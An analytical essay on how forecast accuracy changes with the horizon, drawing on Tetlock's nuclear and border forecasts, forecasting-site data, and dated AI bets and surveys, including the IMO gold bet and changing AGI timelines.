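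## How accuracy changes as the horizon lengthens

Alexander and McCluskey's 2018 predictions all had a five-year horizon, so their scores can't show how either man would have done at one year or at 25. Many people believe that expertise is nearly useless for forecasts five years ahead. Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible* quotes an article, co-written by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, that says most experts forecasting five years ahead do only slightly better than "dart-throwing chimps". Alexander's *Book Review* of Tetlock's *Superforecasting* notes that people often cite Tetlock's first big study as showing that top pundits do no better than the chimp.

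### What Tetlock measured

That study became the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, mostly about the politics, economies and armed forces of some 60 countries. A typical question asked whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

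The forecasts that Tetlock could score by 2005 mostly looked one, three or five years ahead. He reported the results in two bands, which Luke Muehlhauser reproduces in a 2019 review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The table uses two parts of the Brier score from the previous section, miscalibration (lower is better) and discrimination (higher is better).

| Forecasters | Miscalibration, 1–2 years | Miscalibration, mostly 3–5 years | Discrimination, 1–2 years | Discrimination, mostly 3–5 years |
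|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.021 |
| Non-experts | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.021 |

The experts' probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points in the first band and 16 in the second. Their discrimination fell by about a fifth but stayed well above the chimp's chance-level score of zero. Their small lead over people forecasting outside their own field disappeared.

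The chimp compares well with the experts because it is never miscalibrated, like the forecaster who gave every cardinal a 1% chance. The experts' discrimination exceeded their miscalibration by 0.004 at one or two years and fell short of it by 0.005 at three to five, so by a rough reckoning they narrowly beat the chimp over the shorter horizon and narrowly lost to it over the longer one. But the chimp's probabilities contain no information, while a reader who knows that experts are miscalibrated can correct theirs.

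In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject the popular reading of the earlier study. They write that experts struggled to beat forecasters from other fields and simple extrapolation from base rates, but that the study did not show experts were no better than chimps. They add that it also did not show that forecasting is futile beyond five years, because it had no data that bore directly on the question.

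Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which most forecasts looked one to six months ahead, suggests that the limit depends on who is forecasting. In an unpublished project report described in Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy review, ordinary participants were no better than chance at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't about 375 days before a question closed. The "superforecasters", selected by the project for their accuracy, did much better than chance at 375 days, and roughly as well as they did at 125.

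### Bombs and borders over 25 years

To test longer horizons, Tetlock and his co-authors went back to questions asked in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. One set asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people answered in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons, and another 34 answered in 1997, including 11 nuclear specialists. The 1997 group also judged whether regions would secede or borders would move in 40 cases, and nine of them counted as specialists on those questions. The rest were highly educated generalists.

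The table gives the average Brier scores from Tetlock and colleagues. The last column shows the score a forecaster would get by assigning every claim the actual base rate for that horizon. That score is hard to beat because nobody knew those rates in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Came true | Specialists | Generalists | Base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
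| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse as the horizon lengthens in every column, including the last, which involves no judgement. Part of the decline therefore comes from the questions getting harder. Hardly any country tests its first bomb within five years, so predicting that none will usually scores well. Over longer horizons, more of the claims come true, which leaves more room for error.

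The nuclear specialists only matched the base rate at five years, but their error was a third as large as the base rate's at ten years and half as large at 25, so their relative accuracy didn't decline steadily. Skill did fade on borders, where forecasters beat the base rate by about a third at five and ten years but only by about an eighth at 25.

The specialists' probabilities show the same contrast. At 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% to the others. Generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, slightly worse than the generalists' 41% and 14%.

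Nuclear specialists succeeded without predicting that every country would build a bomb. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, while generalists were wrong 45% of the time. One forecaster said in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them. The same forecaster worried about South Asia and thought North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

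The paper suggests that the answers to a few questions might reproduce most of this expertise, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. It also notes that the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession.

Combining several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years. At that horizon, a simple average did slightly better than a more complicated method designed to combine different pieces of information. This may be because disagreements over 5- and 10-year forecasts reflect what different people know, whereas disagreements over 25-year forecasts are mostly noise, which averaging cancels out.

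### Three countries and no nuclear war

The nuclear specialists' lead over the generalists looks very unlikely to be luck (p < 0.001). But the test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases. Only ten came true, all of them for India, Pakistan or North Korea, and five were for Pakistan. The specialists also did well at ruling countries out, but the evidence that they could spot a future nuclear power rests on three countries.

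Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It had few participants, who largely defined their own expertise and spent about a minute on each country. Participants had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, although many of the risks were below 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and concede that any success came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

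They tested how much the results depended on that period by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had become a nuclear power by 2022, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly, but a nuclear war would have reversed it. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

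A forecaster can therefore have a good long-range record and still be wrong about the event that matters most. The paper recommends logarithmic scores for such events.

To look beyond 25 years, the authors fitted a curve to the Brier scores:

B(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)).

Here t is the horizon in years, α is the horizon at which the score reaches 0.5, and β controls the shape of the rise. On this curve, forecasts about borders stop beating always saying 50% soon after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists still beat it after a century. This is weak support for forecasting a century ahead, because the curve depends on only three horizons and always saying 50% is a poor strategy for rare events. Someone who said that no country would ever test a bomb would have scored 0.12 at 25 years, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

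### How risk accumulates

A forecaster who gives a probability for five years and another for 25 needs some way of relating them. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, it fails to happen in T periods with probability (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^T.

In Tetlock and colleagues' example, a 1% annual risk of nuclear war gives a 63% chance of at least one war in a century.

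People commonly make two mistakes when they work out the risk of war over a century from a 1% annual risk. Some add the annual risks and conclude that war is certain. Adding counts a century with two wars twice. The error is small when the total is small, since five years at 1% come to 4.9% rather than 5%, but it is large over long periods. Others average the annual risks and conclude that the risk for the century is also 1%. This mistake is worse, because it makes a dangerous century look as safe as a single year.

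The nuclear and border forecasts made it possible to check which rule people follow when they extend a forecast to a longer period. Someone who puts the risk at 10% for the first five years and thinks it is constant should say 19% for ten years and 41% for 25. On average, people's longer-range answers differed from this rule by 8 percentage points and from simple addition by 10. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their probabilities too slowly. The nuclear specialists came closest to the rule.

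The forecasts of nuclear war show how large the gap can become:

| Horizon | Specialists said | Constant risk, starting from their 5% | Others said | Constant risk, starting from their 13% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' averages are close to what a constant risk implies, while the other group's are far below it. The comparison is rough, because an average of many people's answers may not follow the formula even if each person's answers do. Still, the two groups disagreed by more than a factor of two about the next decade and hardly at all about the next century. That is hard to explain unless some people reasoned inconsistently or expected the risk to change.

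Rounding causes a similar problem. A forecaster who believed an event had a 4% chance of happening within five years had to enter zero. If the risk stayed constant, the chance over 25 years would be 18%, but compounding the entered zero gives zero over any period.

The annual risk may also change over time, as it probably does for a technology still in development. The chance of the event happening over the whole period is then 1 minus the product of the chances of it not happening in each year. Suppose two people both think an event has a 1% annual chance for the next ten years. The first expects the risk to stay at 1% after that, and the second expects it to rise to 3%. Both give a 5% chance for the first five years, so no result from those years can settle which of them is right. Over 25 years, the first should give a 22% chance and the second 43%.

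### Better scores at longer horizons

Forecasting websites have far more data than Tetlock's long-range study, though mostly for short horizons. For the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon analysed 47,548 predictions on PredictionBook, where hobbyists record probabilities and anyone can judge the outcomes. Only 1,369 looked more than five years ahead.

The Brier scores improved as the horizon lengthened. They averaged 0.162 for predictions of less than a year and for those of one to three years, 0.149 for three to five years, and 0.140 beyond five.

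The probable explanation is that people chose different questions for different horizons. Suppose forecasts on easy questions score 0.05 at one year and 0.10 at five, while forecasts on hard ones score 0.20 and 0.25. Both kinds of question are harder to forecast at five years. But if 80% of the one-year questions are hard and 80% of the five-year questions are easy, the average score improves from 0.17 to 0.13. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Dillon built on an earlier study by niplav, and he cites niplav's evidence that this happened on PredictionBook. Forecasts there on any given question were less accurate the further they were from its settlement.

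Dillon used the combined forecast of all users for 798 questions on Metaculus, where moderators decide the outcomes. The average Brier score was 0.151 for forecasts of less than a year, and 0.167 and 0.169 in two longer bands. Accuracy fell with longer horizons, as expected, but the decline is small, and the longer bands also contain different questions.

On both sites, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap tended to grow with the horizon. Dillon fitted straight lines to half of the PredictionBook data to see how one might correct the forecasts. They lowered an 80% forecast to 74% for horizons under a year and to 58% for horizons over five years. He doesn't recommend using these lines as a formula, and the line for horizons over five years would turn a 10% forecast into a negative probability.

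Dillon suggests people neglected base rates. Most questions were about whether something interesting would happen, and most such events don't happen. Users may also have been reluctant to give a very low probability to a plausible event that still had years to occur.

He measured the horizon as the number of days from a prediction to its settlement, which may also explain some of the gap. A claim that something will happen "by 2030" can come true early, but it usually can't fail until 2030. Of 100 such claims with a ten-year deadline and a true probability of 40% each, about 40 should come true. If 20 come true in the first five years, only 20 of the remaining 80 will come true later. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who said 40% every time would then seem overconfident at long range, because only 25% of those claims came true. Measuring the horizon to the deadline, which is known at the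 start, avoids this distortion.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Another approach is to grade forecasts that people made decades ago. Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more when making grants. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from those old forecasts.

Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but still hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

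Even when a grader can tell which forecasts came true, the result may mean little. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Projects usually lacked a simple baseline, such as extending a trend, to show how hard the questions were. Many projects also seem to have had no plan to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. Even if one method did better than another, few studies could show that the method was the cause.

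Muehlhauser's last reason, which would apply even to a perfect study, is that past questions and methods may differ from those that matter to a reader now. Tetlock chose questions with precise wording, ready-made answers and usable base rates. Open Philanthropy's forecasts often had none of these, and some concerned events that had never happened before.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) is the most systematic attempt Muehlhauser found to grade old predictions about technology. Of the nine attributes examined, only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Predicted events were as likely to arrive early as late. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the researchers could not tell why from their data.

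Muehlhauser then commissioned Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the study, to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts, aiming for at least 400. In the notes to his Open Philanthropy review, he explains that he would draw no major conclusions from it because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year. In 1975, for example, someone correctly described the antennas that deep-space ground stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked this forecast as off by 13 years, because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

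Under Mullins's rule, a forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in work in 1990 also counted as wrong, because the share had reached 55% too early, in 1985. The actual figure for 1990 was 58.5%. The rule makes no sense for a forecast that something won't happen, such as the forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000.

Both studies compared the forecasts with random guesses to judge how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser didn't find these comparisons convincing. A random guess on a three-way question like Tetlock's has a one-in-three chance of being right, but for a claim that an invention will appear in about 1990, the chance depends on which years the guesser could have picked and how close counts as correct.

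### Slow variables and AI milestones

Nuclear proliferation is close to the best case for long-range forecasting. It changes slowly, forecasters can learn from earlier cases, and a country usually has to work for years on equipment that outsiders can look for. The question of whether a country has tested a bomb also means nearly the same thing after 25 years. A forecast that AI will reach human level by some date has none of these advantages. No AI has reached that level before, the pace of progress can change within the forecast period, and people may define the milestone differently by the forecast date.

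Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when base rates are volatile. They also wonder whether their best forecasters, who came closest to assuming a constant risk, would be the most vulnerable to a sudden change. If so, good results from a calm period could be a misleading guide to how accurate forecasters will be about AI. They can't test this with their data, because there was no such change in proliferation during the years they covered.

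Some steps towards emulation are more like nuclear proliferation, because researchers can track their progress from year to year, for example by the size of the largest connectome and the cost of reconstructing each neuron. But almost any informed person would correctly forecast that nobody will have mapped a whole human brain by 2031, just as they would have forecast in 1997 that Sweden would not test a nuclear bomb by 2002. A list of such forecasts would earn an excellent Brier score. Whether anyone will have mapped a mouse connectome by 2031 is harder to predict, so it tests a forecaster better.

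Emulation itself is more like nuclear war, since its base rate is also zero, but its zero is much weaker evidence about the future. Nuclear weapons were available throughout the 77 years from 1945 to 2022. If the annual risk of someone using one after the attacks on Japan had been 4%, the chance of getting through that period without another attack would have been only about 4%. The absence of emulations over the same years provides almost no evidence about the chance of one in the 2040s, because nobody yet had the means to build one.

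## How dated AI forecasts and bets have turned out

AI forecasters lacked most of the advantages that helped Tetlock's nuclear specialists, and enough of their forecasts have come due to show how accurate they were. One of the best-documented bets dates from April 2022. A writer on the forum LessWrong had given AI a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu called this estimate strongly overstated in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

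### Two milestones out of seven

They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by a set deadline. They offered even odds for 1 January 2026 and asked for 3:1 in their favour for 1 January 2030. A user named Tomás B. took the earlier bet, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the later one, risking $1,500 to win $500, so he would break even on average if there were a 75% chance of at least two milestones occurring by 2030.

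Barnett soon regretted the list. The table gives his later comments on each milestone.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing earns 25%, and scores were rising fast |
| A training run using 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | Existing growth in computing was enough to get there |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
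| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold may be easier than he had been led to think |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at near-human speed | He still expected to be right |
| Teslas that make under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

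The even bet was also harder to win than it looks. If the seven milestones were independent and each had only a 23% chance, the chance of two or more would be about 50%. In practice, one cause, such as better language models, could bring about several at once, which makes it more likely that either many occur or hardly any do.

Later in 2022, a Google model did far better on MATH than earlier models had. Barnett then downloaded the problems, apparently for the first time, and found many of them simple. He also noticed that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so larger models might already have been able to score much higher. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, which made the expected gain on each bet zero.

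Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, although neither had formally lost. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for instance, but the bet required more than 80% in each of the test's 57 subjects. In February 2025, traders in the play-money market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* still put the pair's chance of winning the 2026 bet at 8%. AI reached the Olympiad milestone that July, but the robot and the Teslas had not yet reached theirs.

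A commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against. Barnett disagreed, because he thought AI would pass all these tests well before it could transform the world. His median date for AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in two years. His median for AI that radically changes human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, with wars and regulation among the possible delays. The bet was a poor test of the original claim, because someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could reasonably have declined a bet that needed a 75% chance of two milestones.

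### A gold medal at 8% or 16%

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano were arguing about how smoothly AI would progress. They had trouble finding a disagreement that would be resolved before the dramatic events both had in mind, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

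Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted them equally could give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, who had given the event half the probability. If no AI won gold, the observer could give Christiano only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky (0.92/0.84). Christiano later moved this rule to a footnote because neither man had thought about the question carefully enough to justify such a large shift.

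In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that this was just enough for gold. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) said that the company's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the result and a Manifold market on the question settled as "yes".

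Yudkowsky won the bet, but like Christiano, he had thought gold unlikely. His Brier score on the question is 0.71, against Christiano's 0.85, and both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. One early trader reported finding the Manifold market at 58% and betting it down to 40%, which he considered a very good deal.

Christiano had written in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Few bettors record this in advance, but doing so makes it harder for the loser to decide afterwards that the question never mattered.

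But Christiano also warned that gold depended on luck, since AI would have four attempts and one year's problems might suit it. A former jury member of a similar contest pointed out that a specialised program might have scored 35 out of 42 on the 2015 problems without being remotely able to solve the hardest one. Something similar seems to have happened in 2025. Epoch AI judged that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had given only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests, and that forecast did better in 2025 than his forecast about gold.

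### Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their terms. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He stakes $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

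Some tasks are everyday ones, such as following a new film's plot and knowing when to laugh. Others require expert work, such as writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code or legal briefs without invented cases. Three of the tasks are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, each with little or no human help. Brundage can win the bet only if AI fails at no more than two tasks, so he needs it to succeed at one or more of those three even if it succeeds at everything else.

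A panel of judges will decide the bet, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if needed. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. This rule keeps Brundage from losing just because nobody had a commercial reason to attempt a task, but it requires the judges to decide what would have happened if someone had.

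Both men will donate their stakes to charities the winner chooses. If Brundage would have given away $20,000 anyway and thinks Marcus's charity would do half as much good as his own, his break-even probability falls from 91% to 82%. Marcus and Brundage advise readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Accepting those odds implies only that he put AI's chance of success below 91%.

The bet is still open, with almost 15 months to run. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. There were only 54 of them, and their forecast is too old to be much of a guide to the chances now. But even if Brundage's true chance were three times as high, his terms would still be bad.

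Marcus has also challenged forecasts with much shorter horizons. His *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* quotes Elon Musk's 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. An investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise a bet against this to $10 million. Musk hadn't said how his guess should be judged, so his supporters could dispute any verdict. But *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* now lists Musk's date as the end of 2026, which suggests he doesn't think his earlier guess came true.

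### What the surveys expected

Surveys and tournaments are a better guide to how forecasters have done in general than one famous bet, which a single person's mistake can decide. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The paper notes that respondents expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within a decade, so events would test how reliable individual experts were.

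That decade is now almost over. The survey's median dates included 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays and 2027 for driving trucks. Language models could write a decent school essay by the end of 2022, about four years early. Translation arrived roughly on time or somewhat early, and the date for trucks has yet to come. Each date was the year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, so even ideal forecasters should see half of their milestones arrive early. The early arrival of essay writing therefore doesn't show that the researchers were too cautious.

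Repeated forecasts on the same benchmarks provide stronger evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, where they had thought a score as high as the actual one very unlikely. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made the best-calibrated forecasts, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, missed by the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

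The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found the same difference between the groups. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part, forecasting threats to humanity and answering related short-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks in those questions, tests how well a model understands long passages.

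| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the AI outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but this doesn't show that they were better forecasters overall. Across all 38 questions that had settled, including ones on energy and weapons, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

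Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Such rules work well for rare events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend. Superforecasters usually do well by expecting things to stay much as they are, and may therefore have done the same in a field that was changing quickly.

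### A coding forecast that failed within months

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that makes new AI forecasts every month. Its 339 experts come from industry, universities and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems that its makers keep updating so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the benchmark, the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools.

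The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon afterwards, about five years early. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that none of those models had solved. A model with a long-run success rate of 14% on such problems would get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time, and a model with a rate of 20% would do so 16% of the time.

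Still, the forecast was for the best score, so a lucky result counts in full. Many companies were testing many models on small problem sets, so a good forecaster should have expected some luck and predicted a higher score than she thought the best model would get without it. The panel also disagreed more than its median suggests, with a quarter of its superforecasters predicting at least 60% by 2030.

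### A year when the benchmark forecasts were close

The main counterexample is a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, in which 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025. The table shows the median forecasts and results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Where OpenAI's o3 model raised a score while the survey was still open, the table uses the higher score as the starting figure.

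| Measure | Start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
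| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench. Some of them had assumed that companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous.

Forecasters expected more progress on SWE-bench Verified than models made. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had held the scores down, since other analyses put the benchmark's error rate at 5 to 10%. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found flaws. If those flaws limited models without inside knowledge of the test to about 84%, a forecast of 88% was too high partly because it overestimated the score the test allowed. But between them, models had solved 87% of the problems, so flaws probably don't explain the whole gap.

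These forecasters weren't typical. Most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less, and half of the whole group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. The group's accuracy may owe more to the short horizon than to its members' views about AI. A year leaves little time for surprises, and people who answered late could already see some of the coming progress in o3's results.

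### Do forecasters overrate deployment?

Many people say this record shows that forecasters underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate its effects in the world. Self-driving vehicles fit this pattern, as McCluskey's 2018 forecast about self-driving trucks, which was also a forecast about employment, was far too optimistic. Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected job losses to cause a surge of public concern about AI, but no such surge occurred.

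Barnett's milestones split the same way. He was wrong about most of the tests that run on a computer, but he still stood by his forecast about the dishwashing robot. The problem also occurs outside AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Domain experts expected the machines to capture 600,000 tonnes in 2024 and superforecasters expected 320,000, but they captured 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than either group had predicted.

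Revenue is the clearest exception. The 2025 forecasters were unusually enthusiastic about AI, yet they expected only about half of what the three companies were earning by the end of the year. An outdated starting figure explains part of the gap. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many forecasters expected it to double or triple. It grew 4.8-fold, whereas tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

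A bettor named Remmelt made a much larger mistake in the same direction. He bet $5,000 against $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, meaning that at least two of these would happen: OpenAI's annual revenue falls below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falls below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion. According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, he put his chance of winning at about 25%, and his opponent put it at 4%. The bet isn't formally over, but revenue would have to collapse within weeks for Remmelt to win.

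Forecasters in the 2025 survey also underrated the danger of AI helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for these weapons from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help.

Forecasters have tended to expect too much of physical machines and too little of software, including the money it earns. This distinction fits these cases better than one between benchmarks and deployment. A company can sell a better chatbot to millions of people within weeks because they already own the phones and computers they need to use it, while a truck company has to buy vehicles, satisfy regulators and avoid rare mistakes that kill people. But the pattern comes from perhaps a dozen cases, chosen when their results were already known, and Musk's guess about superhuman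 AI is already an exception.

Revenue also shows only that people pay for AI, which may do little for their output. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean, well-defined tasks and messy real work among the biggest unresolved questions about AGI. Researchers have tried to measure that gap by putting AI in charge of simulated vending machines and a real café, where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. There is not yet a forecasting record for such work comparable to the one for benchmarks.

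The expert panel's forecasts for 2030 and later should eventually add to this record, but none has settled yet. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects that by 2030 AI will assist with 18% of US work hours, use 7% of the country's electricity and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. The panel also expects people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023.

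### Moving dates for AGI

Nobody can grade an AGI forecast until AGI arrives or the deadline passes, but people can track how the forecast changes. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years. In the four years to early 2025, the expected wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five.

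Since then, the Metaculus date has moved later again. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*. By late July, the median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. The median for another Metaculus question, on "weakly general AI", was August 2028, about four years earlier, mainly because the definitions differ.

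The expert panel gives a much later date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held both median expert views would give such AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

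The gap of almost 20 years between Metaculus and the panel may come as much from the definition as from disagreement about technology. "Every occupation" is a strict requirement, since a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay the date by decades. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* criticizes another of the panel's questions, which made respondents choose only among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030.

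Surprising news should change people's forecasts, so large revisions don't prove that the earlier forecasts were careless. But a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her own revisions. If she gives AGI by 2033 a 50% chance and expects to say 60% next year, she should say 60% now. All five groups moved in the same direction for several years, which suggests that many forecasters were reacting too slowly. Metaculus forecasts have moved to later dates since early 2025, which is a reason not to assume that the trend will continue.

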